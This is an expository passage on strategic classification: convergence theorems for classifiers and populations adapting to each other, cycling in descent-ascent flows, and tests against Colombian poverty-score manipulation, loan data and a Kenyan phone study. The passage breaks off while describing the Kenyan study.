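Suppose everyone has a score of 640 in one distribution and 680 in another. One halfway point is a mixture, with half the people at each score. The other puts everyone at 660, where people would be if they had all walked half the distance. **Displacement convexity** means convexity along paths of this second kind, in which each person moves in a straight line according to the best transport plan. The convexity is uniform, with constant $\eta>0$, if the energy $G$ stays below the weighted average of its end values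 by a margin that grows with the distance between the ends:

$$(1-s)\,G(\rho_0)+s\,G(\rho_1)-G(\rho_s)\;\ge\;\frac\eta2\,s(1-s)\,W_2(\rho_0,\rho_1)^2 .$$

Here $\rho_s$ is the distribution a fraction $s$ of the way from $\rho_0$ to $\rho_1$.

Whether the interaction term is convex depends on the choice of path. With $W(z)=z^2/2$, the term is zero for either group alone, because everyone in the group has the same score. The term is 200 for the mixture, so it fails the test for ordinary convexity. It is zero again when everyone is at 660, so it passes the test for displacement convexity.

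The curvature of the Kullback-Leibler cost depends on the shape of the reference distribution. If the reference is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the whole population shifts by $d$, the cost is $\alpha d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. This is the effort term $\frac a2z^2$ of the two-number model, with $a=\alpha/\sigma^2$.

### Theorem 2

The convergence theorem for aligned objectives rests on three assumptions:

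- The losses $f_1$ and $f_2$ are smooth and never negative. The curvature of $f_1$ is at least $\lambda_1\ge0$ in every direction, including directions in which features and parameters change together. The curvature of $f_2$ in the parameters is at least $\lambda_2\ge0$.
- The logarithm of the reference density curves downward by at least $\tilde\lambda>0$ everywhere. For a normal distribution, $\tilde\lambda=1/\sigma^2$.
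- The interaction function $W$ is smooth, convex, symmetric and never negative, and its slope grows at most in proportion to distance.

The first assumption also limits how steeply the losses may fall as the parameters grow. The proof for aligned objectives does not use this limit, and Conger and colleagues (2024) drop it from their version.

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive and the process starts with finite variance and energy, then $G_a$ has exactly one minimum. Both sides converge to it, with

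$$G_a(t)-G_a(\infty)\le e^{-2\lambda_at}\big(G_a(0)-G_a(\infty)\big),\qquad \overline W(t)\le c\,e^{-\lambda_at},$$

where $\overline W(t)$ is the distance from the minimum at time $t$, $c$ depends on the starting point, and the rate is

$$\lambda_a=\lambda_1+\min(\lambda_2+\beta,\;\alpha\tilde\lambda).$$

| Constant | Meaning for the lender | With the logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_1$ | Least curvature of the loss on strategic applicants when scores and threshold can both move | 0, because raising the threshold and every score equally changes nothing |
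| $\lambda_2$ | Least curvature of the loss on fixed applicants as the threshold moves | 0, because the loss flattens far from the threshold |
| $\beta$ | How strongly the lender holds to its original threshold | Unaffected |
| $\alpha$ | How costly it is for applicants to leave the reference distribution | Unaffected |
| $\tilde\lambda$ | How tightly the reference scores cluster | Unaffected |

For the logistic loss, the guaranteed rate is thus the smaller of $\beta$ and $\alpha\tilde\lambda$, and it comes entirely from each side's reluctance to move. With $\beta=1$, $\alpha=0.1$ and a reference with standard deviation 1, the rate is 0.1, and the bound on the distance halves about every 7 units of time. The applicants' term, $\alpha\tilde\lambda$, is the smaller one here, so increasing $\beta$ would not improve the guarantee. Increasing $\alpha$ would, but it would also keep applicants closer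 to the reference, where they do less to reduce the lender's errors.

### When the classifier also learns weights

The assumption about $f_1$ is easy to meet if the lender only moves a threshold, but it fails if the lender trains a weight $w$ that multiplies the feature $z$. The loss on a defaulter is then $\log(1+e^{wz})$, which is convex in $w$ and $z$ separately but not jointly. When both change, its curvature in some directions is negative and can come arbitrarily close to $-1$.

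The same kind of coupling drove the runaway in the two-number model. Conger, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) make the general point for any number of interacting distributions in *Monotone Multispecies Flows*. Their condition for convergence depends partly on the coupling, so it is not enough for each side's energy to be convex in that side's own choice.

The 2024 version of the theorem allows $f_1$ to have negative curvature if the other terms outweigh it. In the example with a weight, the guaranteed rate becomes $\min(\beta,\alpha\tilde\lambda)-1$. The guarantee therefore holds if $\beta$ and $\alpha\tilde\lambda$ are both above 1, which means neither side can move far without a considerable penalty. Otherwise the process may still converge, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

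### How the proof works

The first step is to add up the curvatures of the energy $G_a$ along a displacement path. The loss on strategic applicants contributes at least $\lambda_1$ times the squared distance moved by both sides together. The other loss and the lender's cost contribute $\lambda_2+\beta$ times the lender's squared distance, and the Kullback-Leibler term contributes $\alpha\tilde\lambda$ times the population's squared distance. The interaction term's contribution is nonnegative. The sum is at least $\lambda_a\overline W^2$, so $G_a$ is uniformly displacement convex.

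This makes the minimum unique. If there were two, the point halfway between them would have lower energy than either, which is a contradiction. It also means that two aligned sides cannot end at a pair of choices that neither can improve alone when a better pair exists.

The second step is the HWI inequality, named after the usual symbols for energy ($H$), distance ($W$) and dissipation ($I$). Dissipation, written $D$ here, is the rate at which the energy falls. It equals the population's mean squared speed plus the lender's squared speed. For any two states $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$ of the system,

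$$G_a(\gamma_0)-G_a(\gamma_1)\le\overline W\sqrt{D(\gamma_0)}-\frac{\lambda_a}2\overline W^2,$$

where $\overline W$ is the distance between them. An ordinary convex function obeys the same rule: how far it can drop over a given distance depends on its slope at the start and its curvature.

Now let $\gamma_1$ be the minimum. The largest value of the right-hand side over all distances is $D/(2\lambda_a)$, so the dissipation is at least $2\lambda_a$ times the remaining energy gap. For the function $\frac\lambda2x^2$, this bound is an equality, since the squared slope is $\lambda^2x^2$ and the gap is $\frac\lambda2x^2$.

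The last step uses the fact that the energy falls at rate $D$. The gap therefore shrinks at a rate of at least $2\lambda_a$ times its own size, which gives the factor $e^{-2\lambda_at}$. Setting $\gamma_0$ in the HWI inequality to the minimum shows that $\overline W^2$ is at most $2/\lambda_a$ times the gap, so the distance shrinks too, with an exponent half as large because the bound is on the squared distance.

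The argument requires the equations to have sufficiently smooth solutions. Conger and colleagues expect standard methods to prove this but leave the details to later work.

### Who gains along the way

Because $G_a$ never rises, the lender has a guarantee at every moment as well as in the limit. Suppose the population starts at its reference, the lender starts at $x_0$, and people do not influence one another. The population's cost is then zero at the start, so

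$$L(t)\le L(0)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\,|\,\tilde\rho).$$

The lender's loss never exceeds its initial value, and the further the population has moved from the reference, the larger the guaranteed improvement.

The strategic group has no such guarantee. If the lender starts with a very high threshold, it rejects many people who would repay, so retraining lowers the threshold. Applicants who would default and prefer a refusal are then more likely to get a loan. They can lower their scores in response, but this takes effort, and they may end up worse off than at the start even though their objectives are aligned with the lender's.

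### Where the population ends up

At rest, nobody can change the energy by moving, so the first variation is the same at every score. Without interaction, this means for the aligned case that

$$f_1(z,x_\infty)+\alpha\log\frac{\rho_\infty(z)}{\tilde\rho(z)}=\text{constant},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho_\infty(z)=\frac1Z\,\tilde\rho(z)\,e^{-f_1(z,x_\infty)/\alpha},$$

where $Z$ makes the shares add up to 1. In the competing case the cost has the opposite sign, which gives

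$$\rho_\infty(z)=\frac1Z\,\tilde\rho(z)\,e^{+f_1(z,x_\infty)/\alpha}.$$

Both formulas reweight the reference. An aligned population becomes thinner where the classifier's loss is high, and a competing one becomes denser there.

For the logistic loss, the aligned weight is $(1-q)^{1/\alpha}$ and the competing weight is $(1-q)^{-1/\alpha}$, where $q$ is the probability of approval. In an example with $a=2$ and $\alpha=1$, the reference consists of 2,000 defaulters, half of them one point below the final threshold and half one point above it.

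| | One point below | One point above |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of approval | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Loss $f_1$ | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| Aligned weight | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Aligned population | 1,762 | 238 |
| Competing weight | 1.135 | 8.389 |
| Competing population | 238 | 1,762 |

The average chance of wrongly approving a defaulter is 50 percent in the reference population, 21 percent in the aligned population and 79 percent in the competing one. The cost $\alpha$ has a large effect. At $\alpha=0.1$, fewer than one person in 400 million would remain on the side the group wants to avoid.

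The aligned weight always lies between 0 and 1, but the competing weight has no upper limit. A competing steady state can therefore exist only if the reference distribution falls off quickly enough at high scores to offset that weight. A normal distribution falls off quickly enough for any positive $\alpha$. In both the aligned and competing cases, random movement keeps some people at every score that occurs in the reference.

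These formulas contain the final threshold, which in turn depends on the population. For the logistic loss, setting the slope of $L$ to zero gives

$$x_\infty=x_0+\frac a\beta\Big(\text{average of }q\text{ over }\rho_\infty-\text{average of }1-q\text{ over }\pi\Big).$$

The lender's threshold ends higher than it started if wrongful approvals are more likely than wrongful rejections, each averaged over its own group. If the average chance of a wrongful rejection is 15 percent and $\beta=1$, the threshold ends 0.12 points higher with the aligned population in the table and 1.28 points higher with the competing one.

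### Two simulations

Conger and colleagues (2023) simulated the aligned case with one feature, the logistic loss, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=1$. The population's initial distribution was also its reference. The strategic group moved away from the fixed group, which made the two easier to separate with a single threshold. Both the classifier and the strategic group did better than at the start, and by time 40 both appeared to have stopped moving.

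This separation is expected from the steady-state formula. With $\alpha=0.1$ and no interaction, the weight is $(1-q)^{10}$, which is close to 1 well below the threshold but only about 0.001 at the threshold.

However, the simulation included an interaction, $W=\frac1{20}(1+z)^{-1}$, that does not satisfy the third assumption. The run's convergence is therefore evidence that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary, but it does not test the theorem's predicted convergence rate. The interaction's effect is also unclear. Conger and colleagues say it draws neighbours together, but if $z$ is distance, $W$ falls as people move apart, and under the paper's own sign rule such a term pushes people away from each other.

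In a second simulation, without interaction, both groups responded to the classifier. People with label 0 competed with it, and people with label 1 were aligned with it. In lending terms, everyone wanted approval, so this is the mixed pool of applicants that one sign convention could not describe. Both groups moved towards higher scores. The repayers' movement helped the classifier, while the highest-scoring defaulters got the approvals they wanted. Both groups and the classifier appeared to have converged by time 20, although no theorem in the paper covers this case.

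The choice of loss may exaggerate how far the defaulters move. With $a=2$, an applicant five points above the threshold is already almost certain of approval. Before costs, another point improves her objective by about 0.00004 if she would repay and by 2 if she would default. The gain is so much larger for the defaulter because the logarithmic loss keeps growing as the classifier assigns a higher probability to the wrong outcome. A real defaulter gains nothing from that higher probability once she has the loan.

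## 2024 to 2026: both sides adapting at comparable speeds

For competing objectives, the convergence that Conger and colleagues proved in 2023 applies only when the lender adapts much faster or much more slowly than its applicants. When both adapt at similar speeds, even a very simple game can fail to converge.

Suppose the population adjusts $z$ to raise $f(z,x)=zx$, and the classifier adjusts $x$ to lower it. Then $\dot z=x$ and $\dot x=-z$, so the rate of change of $z^2+x^2$ is $2zx-2xz=0$. The pair circles the origin forever at a fixed distance, because the coupling turns the path and this version of the two-number model has no cost terms to pull it inward.

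### Noise as a possible remedy

One idea is to let each side spread over many positions and move partly at random. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues introduced this version in 2020, as Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026) recount in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*. The population raises, and the classifier lowers, the energy

$$F(\rho,\mu)=\iint f\,d\rho\,d\mu-\varepsilon\int\rho\log\rho+\varepsilon\int\mu\log\mu .$$

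The integral $\int\rho\log\rho$ is lower for distributions that are more spread out, so both sides gain from spreading. The strength of the random movement is set by $\varepsilon$. The classifier is now also a distribution, $\mu$, as when a lender draws its threshold at random for each applicant. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues showed that if the process converges, it converges to the unique Nash equilibrium of $F$, but they left open whether it converges.

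Noise alone cannot guarantee this. With $f=zx$ on an unbounded line, each side's drift depends only on the other side's average, so the two averages circle exactly as before, however strong the noise is. Later work either restricts both sides to a bounded space or uses payoffs that keep them from moving arbitrarily far away.

With that restriction there was reason for optimism. If one side stays fixed, the noise makes the other converge exponentially fast from any start, under mild conditions. In 2024 Wang and Chizat posed the general case as an open problem. Seo, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent—ascent and associated particle system*, divide it into three questions:

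- Does the process converge from every starting point when both sides move at the same speed?
- If not, does it at least converge from starting points near the equilibrium?
- In either case, how fast?

### Convergence without a speed gap

Conger and colleagues (2024) answered the first question for energies that curve the right way everywhere. Their Theorem 3.4 requires the energy to be uniformly displacement concave in the population's distribution and uniformly displacement convex in the classifier's. For the lender and its strategic applicants, the condition is that

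$$\lambda_c=\min\big(\alpha\tilde\lambda-\Lambda_1,\;\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\beta\big)$$

is positive. The constants $\alpha$, $\tilde\lambda$, $\lambda_2$ and $\beta$ mean the same as in the aligned theorem. Here $\lambda_1$ is the least curvature of the loss on strategic applicants when only the threshold changes, and the new constant $\Lambda_1$ is the greatest curvature of that loss when only their scores change.

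The theorem also requires smooth losses and costs, a convex interaction among applicants, and a start with finite variance and finite speeds. There is then exactly one Nash equilibrium, and the combined distance from it satisfies

$$\overline W(t)\le e^{-\lambda_c t}\,\overline W(0).$$

The speeds do not have to differ. In the two-number model, $\lambda_c$ is the smaller of $a$ and $b$, whatever the coupling.

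The term $-\Lambda_1$ makes the condition harder to meet than the aligned one. A competing population moves toward higher loss, where a convex loss is steeper, so the cost of moving has to steepen faster than the loss does. The logistic loss with $a=2$ has a maximum curvature of 1, so with a normal reference distribution of standard deviation 1, the applicants' cost $\alpha$ must exceed 1. At $\alpha=1.5$ and $\beta=1$, $\lambda_c$ is 0.5 and the distance at least halves every 1.4 units of time. At $\alpha=0.1$, the value in the aligned simulation, $\lambda_c$ is $-0.9$ and the guarantee does not hold. An aligned population with the same costs has a guaranteed rate of 0.1.

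### Why the coupling cancels

When the classifier and the population have competing objectives, they do not minimize the same energy function, so Conger and colleagues compare two copies of the whole system that start in different states.

Match each person in the first copy with one in the second, using the transport plan that moves people the least. Consider a matched pair whose scores differ by $u$, in copies whose thresholds differ by $v$. For small gaps, the loss changes $u$ at the rate $f_{zz}u+f_{zx}v$ and $v$ at the rate $-f_{xz}u-f_{xx}v$, where subscripts denote second derivatives. Half the squared gap, $\frac12(u^2+v^2)$, therefore changes at the rate

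$$f_{zz}u^2+f_{zx}uv-f_{xz}uv-f_{xx}v^2 .$$

The two mixed derivatives are equal, so the middle terms cancel. For larger gaps, the same cancellation occurs at every point on the straight line between the two states. Only each side's own curvature remains, and with the costs added, the expression is at most $-\lambda_c(u^2+v^2)$.

The comparison still works when movement is random, because if both copies receive the same random shocks, the shocks cancel in the difference between them. A convex interaction can only bring the copies closer.

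Any two solutions therefore approach each other at rate $\lambda_c$. Conger and colleagues also show that the variances stay bounded, and it follows, much as it did for repeated retraining, that a single resting state exists. Classical proofs that equilibria exist assume a bounded set of choices, which is not needed here.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one of the paper's simulations, a classifier trained by ordinary gradient descent competed with a population at $\lambda_c=-0.483$, and both sides still converged, at a measured rate of 0.192. The constant $\Lambda_1$ reflects the point where the loss curves most, but most of the population may be elsewhere.

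### More than two sides, and partly opposed aims

The cancellation requires two sides with exactly opposite interests in the coupling. *Monotone Multispecies Flows* (Conger and colleagues, 2025) replaces this requirement with monotonicity, a condition that applies to any number of populations with separate objectives. Roughly, for any two states of the system, the velocities must on balance bring them closer together. This again implies a unique resting state, which is the Nash equilibrium when every population descends its own energy. The paper also simulates market competition among four players, and the simulation converges.

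The two-number model shows how this condition treats partly opposed aims. Suppose inflation harms the lender with strength $c_1$ and benefits applicants with strength $c_2$. The squared gap then shrinks at every moment if

$$ab>\Big(\frac{c_1-c_2}{2}\Big)^2 .$$

When the two strengths are equal, the right-hand side is zero and the coupling does not matter. When $c_2=-c_1$, the objectives are aligned and the condition becomes $ab>c_1^2$. In general, the coupling affects the condition only through the difference between the two strengths. With $a=b=1$, strengths of 20 and 21 satisfy the condition, but strengths of 2 and $-1$ differ too much for the guarantee to apply.

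### A payoff that cycles forever

In April 2026 Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien showed that the answer to the first question is no for general payoffs. In the letters used here, their payoff is

$$f(z,x)=czx-\frac{x^2}2+\frac{x^4}{12}+\frac{z^2}2-\frac{z^4}{12},$$

which the $z$ side raises and the $x$ side lowers. Without noise, and with each side at a single point, the equations are

$$\dot x=-cz+x-\frac{x^3}3,\qquad \dot z=cx+z-\frac{z^3}3 .$$

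Without the interaction between them, each side would settle at $\sqrt3$ or $-\sqrt3$, about 1.73 from the origin. Near the origin, this model reduces to the two-number model with $a=b=-1$, which spirals outward. Further out, the fourth powers reverse the outward push.

One can see where the spiral must end from the squared distance $r^2=x^2+z^2$. The coupling cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{d}{dt}r^2=2r^2-\frac23\,(x^4+z^4).$$

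Since $x^4+z^4$ lies between $r^4/2$ and $r^4$, the distance $r$ from the origin grows whenever $r^2$ is below 3 and shrinks whenever it is above 6. Every path that does not start at the origin ends up in the ring between these values. If $c\ge1$, the ring contains no rest point, so the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem on motion in the plane implies that it contains a closed cycle. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien show that there is only one such cycle and that it attracts all these paths.

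The angle changes at a rate between $c-1/2$ and $c+1/2$, so one turn takes between $4\pi/(2c+1)$ and $4\pi/(2c-1)$ units of time, or between 0.60 and 0.66 at $c=10$. As the coupling grows, each turn takes less time, but the cycle stays in the ring and approaches a circle of radius 2.

### Why a little noise does not stop it

The theorem for the noisy system applies when the coupling is strong and the noise is weak enough for that coupling. If both sides start at a point on the cycle, their distributions stay concentrated around a point that keeps moving along it. Their averages circle the origin forever, so the distributions never converge, even though a Nash equilibrium exists.

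Noise does not scatter each side's members across different stages of the turn, which could break the cycle. The coupling depends only on the other side's average, so it pushes every member of the $x$ side equally and has no effect on how far each one is from that side's own average, $m$. Small differences from the average grow or shrink at the rate $1-m^2$, so they grow while $m$ is within 1 of zero and shrink during the rest of the turn.

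Over a full turn on the noiseless cycle, the average of $m^2$ is at least 1.5, so differences shrink overall. Strong coupling makes the turns short, so differences have little time to grow before they start to shrink again. Weak noise adds little new spread in each turn. For large $c$, the average of $m^2$ approaches 2, so small differences shrink at a rate of about 1 and the variance on each side settles near $\varepsilon$.

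Stronger noise appears to stop the cycle. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien simulated 500 particles on each side at $c=1.5$. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, the averages and variances became seemingly periodic. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, they became constant, and the particles' distribution resembled a mixture of four bell curves, as expected when each side has two favoured positions. The runs ended at time 20, after roughly three to six turns of the noiseless cycle, so they are weaker evidence about the long run than the theorem, but the theorem does not establish how strong the coupling has to be.

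The constant $\lambda_c$ for this payoff is $-1$ at both noise levels, so a negative value can occur with either a cycle or convergence.

### Convergence from nearby starting points

Seo and colleagues answered the other two questions. They assume that both sides move on a torus, which in one dimension is an interval with its ends joined, and that the payoff is twice continuously differentiable, though not necessarily convex or concave. If the starting distributions are close enough to the equilibrium in Wasserstein-2 distance, both sides converge to it exponentially fast.

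Their proof uses a property of the equilibrium itself. Let $V(x)$ be the average payoff at $x$ against the other side's equilibrium distribution. The side that lowers the payoff then has the distribution $\mu^*\propto e^{-V}$ when the noise strength is 1. Shift its members slightly, by an amount proportional to $g(x)$. In one dimension, the curvature of the energy along this shift is

$$\int\big((g')^2+V''g^2\big)\,d\mu^*=\int\big(g'-V'g\big)^2d\mu^* .$$

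The left-hand side contains $V''$, which can be negative, but the right-hand side is a square and cannot be. At equilibrium, the noise therefore always offsets any curvature of the wrong sign in the payoff. Seo and colleagues show that the total is strictly positive for the shifts that matter and stays positive near equilibrium. Convergence then follows because the coupling cancels, as it did for Conger and colleagues. The argument needs the equilibrium condition as well as the noise, because the two sides are equal only when $\mu^*\propto e^{-V}$.

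The guaranteed rate can be extremely low. On a torus with sides of length 1, both sides converge at any rate below a constant that is itself at least

$$4\pi^2\varepsilon\,e^{-R/\varepsilon},$$

where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoff. With $R=1$ this bound is about 14.5 at $\varepsilon=1$ and 0.00018 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. In the second case, halving the distance could take almost 4,000 units of time.

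Cycles can still occur from other starting points after the ends of the interval are joined. Seo and colleagues replace each coordinate in the cycling payoff with a long-period sine wave, which is nearly a straight line around the origin, and show that the cycle persists, so the same game can converge from one starting point and cycle forever from another. Wang and Chizat also proved local convergence separately that year. They require the starting distributions to be close in a stricter sense, which excludes distributions concentrated at points, but their method extends to some unbounded spaces.

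### A finite number of people

These theorems apply to infinite populations. Seo and colleagues also prove that, with $N$ particles on each side, a system that starts near the equilibrium stays near it for a time that grows exponentially with $N$. The expected distance from the equilibrium first falls at a rate that does not depend on $N$, then levels off at an error proportional to $N^{-\eta}$. With up to three features, $\eta=1/4$, so halving the error requires sixteen times as many particles. With ten features, $\eta=1/10$, so it requires about a thousand times as many.

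The time limit is needed because random movement will eventually carry any finite population away from the equilibrium. If a stable cycle also exists, nobody knows what share of its time the population would spend near the cycle in the very long run.

### What a speed gap adds

A large enough difference in speed restores convergence from every starting point if there is noise. Seo and colleagues summarise two such results. Ma and Ying (2022) take the limit in which the fast side is always at its noisy best response. The slow side then descends a single energy function of its own, and the process converges. Lu (2023) allows a finite but large enough ratio of speeds and assumes a log-Sobolev inequality, which makes each side converge exponentially while the other is held fixed.

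Noise and a difference in speeds both matter for the cycling payoff. Without noise, its rest point at the origin is unstable at every ratio of speeds, as in the two-number model with $a=b=-1$. With weak noise but equal speeds, Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien's cycle persists. In a companion paper, Mourrat shows why the log-Sobolev inequality alone does not guarantee convergence. He constructs a game in which each side chooses a point and would converge exponentially if the other stood still, but the two together fail to converge.

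Other researchers have changed the procedure instead of the speeds. Some reduce the noise gradually, and others let each side respond to an average of past slopes, much as a lender might retrain on old data as well as new.

### Which classifiers meet the conditions

Whether Theorem 3.4 applies to a lender depends on the loss and on which parameters the lender trains. The table assumes a logistic approval probability $q$ with $a=2$ and a normal reference distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The second row measures errors by their probability, which is $q$ for a defaulter and $1-q$ for a repayer.

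| Loss and trained parameters | Condition on applicants | Condition on lender |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic loss, threshold only | $\alpha/\sigma^2>1$ | $\beta>0$ |
| Probability of error, threshold only | $\alpha/\sigma^2>0.385$ | $\beta>0.77$ |
| Logarithmic loss, threshold and weight | No cost is high enough | $\beta>0$ |

The probability of error levels off when a decision is clearly wrong, so applicants gain less from moving further, and a lower cost is enough to restrain them. But the probability of error is not convex in the threshold, so the lender needs a stronger penalty. In the last row, the curvature of the loss in an applicant's score can reach $w^2/4$, where $w$ is the weight on the score. The theorem places no limit on $w$, so no fixed cost can offset this curvature for every $w$.

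The guarantee depends on the reference distribution as well as the loss. Suppose the defaulters' original scores form two equal bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres 4 points apart. Midway between them, the logarithm of the density curves upward, and $\tilde\lambda$ is $-3$. Raising $\alpha$ then makes the problem worse, and the guarantee fails for any convex loss. The same happens whenever the centres are more than two standard deviations apart. The theorem also excludes populations whose members try to keep away from one another, because it requires a convex interaction.

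### Can a classification loss cycle?

The cycling payoff is not a classification loss, partly because $czx$ has no lower limit. A lender with this payoff would also prefer two opposite parameter values equally over the point between them, whereas a lender with a convex loss and a penalty for leaving its starting threshold would not.

A logistic loss can still produce a cycle in a two-number illustration. Let all strategic applicants share one score $z$, and let $x$ be the threshold. Both start from 0, and both have a quadratic cost with curvature 0.2. If the lender adapts $s$ times as fast as the applicants, then

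$$\dot z=2q-0.2z,\qquad \dot x=s\,(2q-0.2x),\qquad q=\frac1{1+e^{-2(z-x)}} .$$

The only rest point is $z=x=5$, where applicants have an even chance of approval. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because applicants would gain by moving in either direction. Near it, the score's deviation $u$ and the threshold's deviation $v$ follow $\dot u=0.8u-v$ and $\dot v=s(u-1.2v)$. The rest point is stable if $1.2s>0.8$, so the lender must adapt more than two thirds as fast as the applicants.

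If the lender is at least as fast as the applicants, no cycle is possible, because the flow shrinks every area in the $(z,x)$ plane and the area inside a closed cycle would have to stay the same. If the lender is less than two thirds as fast as the applicants, the path moves away from the rest point but stays bounded, so by the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem it must approach a cycle.

A very slow lender keeps raising the threshold while applicants inflate their scores to nearly 10. When the threshold passes about 8, the remaining chance of approval no longer justifies the effort, and scores fall almost to 0. The lender then lowers the threshold until, at about 2, inflating becomes worthwhile again and the cycle repeats.

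Real applicants do not all have the same score, and this could end the cycle. If they also move at random, and the lender waits long enough at each threshold, they divide themselves between inflating and not inflating. Their response then changes smoothly with the threshold, and a lender following its slope faces the strongly convex function

$$\alpha\log\mathbb E_{z\sim\tilde\rho}\,e^{f_1(z,x)/\alpha}+\frac\beta2x^2,$$

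which is the competing energy once the applicants have fully responded, so the lender settles. With weak noise, however, applicants rarely switch between the two positions by chance, and the lender might have to wait an extremely long time. At speeds between these extremes, most applicants would stay bunched at one position or the other for much of each cycle. A lasting cycle in a whole population is therefore plausible, but none of the theorems above decides whether it occurs.

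## Tests against census, loan and field data

Testing these models against real life requires records of a decision rule and the people it classifies, ideally while both are changing. One of the largest such datasets comes from Colombia, where a poverty score determined who could get subsidised health insurance.

### Colombia's poverty index

From 1994 to 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed families at home and gave each one a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on answers about housing, utilities, education, work and income. In cities, families with a score of 47 or less qualified for the insurance. Sometime after July 1997, the central government explained the exact formula to municipal officials.

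*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) studied the scores of about 18 million people in urban areas. Without manipulation, about as many people should score just above the eligibility threshold of 47 as just below it. Until 1997, the estimated yearly drop in the density of scores at the threshold was at most 0.08 and could have been due to chance. It was 0.868 in 1998 and reached 1.683 in 2001. Household surveys that had no bearing on benefits showed no such drop in 1997 or 2003, so a recession in 1999 does not explain it.

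Much of the manipulation seems to have happened in municipal offices. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month, and 97 percent of them scored below 47. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31. In the months before mayoral elections, the drop was larger in municipalities where the previous election had been close. This fits Camacho and Conover's explanation that politicians lowered scores to win votes.

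Before officials knew the formula, many people believed that an interview alone would qualify them, and municipalities held more interviews around elections. Local politicians therefore responded first to what voters believed about the eligibility rule and later to the rule itself. Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7 percent of the health and social security budget.

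In 2003 the government began to introduce a new index with a secret formula, but manipulation continued. Bottia, Cardona-Sosa and Medina (2012), in *El SISBEN como mecanismo de focalización individual del régimen subsidiado en salud*, compared people's answers to similar questions in two surveys and estimated that about 17 percent of the households with subsidised insurance had got it through distorted answers.

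### Fitting the model to the scores

Conger and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the change between 1995 and 1998 with their competing model. They kept the threshold at 47 throughout, so the exercise tests only the population's response and not the two-way dynamics. Half the population consisted of families too well off to qualify, whose scores started from the normal distribution $N(54,10)$ and could change. The other half stayed fixed and made up the rest of the 1995 distribution. A strategic family with score $z$ received the benefit

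$$1-q(z,47)-0.06z,$$

which is its probability of qualifying plus a small preference for lower scores.

With $\alpha=0.1$, the first part of the benefit multiplies the number of people at each score by $e^{10(1-q)}$ in the steady-state formula for a competing population. This factor is about 6,700 at a score of 46 and about 3 at 48, so the model produces a sharp drop at the threshold, as in the real data.

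Conger and colleagues chose the benefit so that the model would end at the 1998 distribution, so the match is not a prediction. The real scores were also still changing in 1998, and the drop nearly doubled between then and 2001. The data from those later years could have been used to test the model.

The paper's simulation was expected to converge at a rate of 0.01. The population's loss approached its final value at a rate of 0.00995 and the classifier's at 0.0102, while the distance from the 1998 distribution shrank at 0.0114. These rates are in the simulation's own units of time, so they don't measure how fast scores changed in Colombia.

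The expected rate is doubtful because it leaves out the curvature of the approval probability. It is $\alpha$ divided by the variance, $0.1/10 = 0.01$, while the curvature can reach 0.385 when $a=2$. Including the curvature lowers the guaranteed rate to $-0.375$, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The simulation may still converge because most strategic families end up below the threshold, where the curvature has the sign that favors convergence.

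The starting distribution also conflicts with Camacho and Conover's charts for 1994 and 1997 if its variance is 10. Strategic families at a score of 54 would then make up 6.3 percent of the whole population per point of score, but the charts peak at about 4 percent, so the number of other families near 54 would have to be negative. If 10 is the standard deviation instead, the conflict disappears, but the expected rate falls to 0.001.

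The model also differs from the Colombian case because it has the same people gradually changing their scores. The census generally interviewed each household only once, so the distributions for different years describe different people. Conger and colleagues (2023) cited the case as an example of a population misreporting its data, but an official who enters the same answers for 45,000 people is not making small changes to each person's score. People who moved only as far as they needed to would have stopped just below 47 rather than at 31.

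### Loan applicants who influence one another

In a second exercise, Conger and colleagues (2024) used real loan applications to simulate how 1,000 applicants would respond to a classifier. Only ineligible applicants could change their data, and they could change only two of the eleven features, their age and the number of times they had been at least 90 days late with a payment. The researchers chose these two because they gave the lowest classification loss of any pair. Real applicants could hardly change either one except by lying, and a lender can usually check both.

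The applicants took 500 steps for each step of the classifier, so the simulation was close to the fast-population limit. They also influenced one another, as people might if they compared applications and results. Applicants moved away from each other under one rule, and away from close neighbours but towards more distant applicants under the other.

The classifier's overall accuracy was about the same under both rules, but its accuracy on ineligible applicants was not:

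| Ineligible applicants | Accuracy with repulsion only | Accuracy with repulsion nearby and attraction further away |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected at the start | 96% | 90% |
| Approved by mistake at the start | 20% | 9% |

Of the applicants in the second row, 80 percent still got a loan under the first rule and 91 percent under the second rule. A lender that looked only at overall accuracy would miss this difference. The simulation combined real features with simulated responses, so it cannot show which rule is closer to how real applicants influence one another. Neither interaction is convex, so the convergence theorem does not cover them.

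### A population that splits

The third exercise used entirely simulated data to compare two ways of training a classifier when the population has competing objectives. The first method changes the classifier slightly at random, waits for people to respond and records their average features. It then fits a linear model of how that average depends on the classifier, and chooses the classifier that would be best if that model were correct. The second method is ordinary gradient descent on the current data.

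The method based on averages left the classifier near 0. Gradient descent moved it to the right and achieved a lower loss because the population split into two groups. The average hid the split, so the first method underestimated the effect of the group that broke away.

The run that converged even though $\lambda_c$ was $-0.483$ used gradient descent. The comparison shows that ignoring a split can lead to worse results, but it doesn't measure how often real populations split, because Conger and colleagues generated the population with their own equations.

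### Paying people in Kenya to change their behaviour

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) measured the real responses of 1,557 smartphone owners recruited in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app resembled those of Kenyan lenders that score borrowers by their phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them, such as their income.

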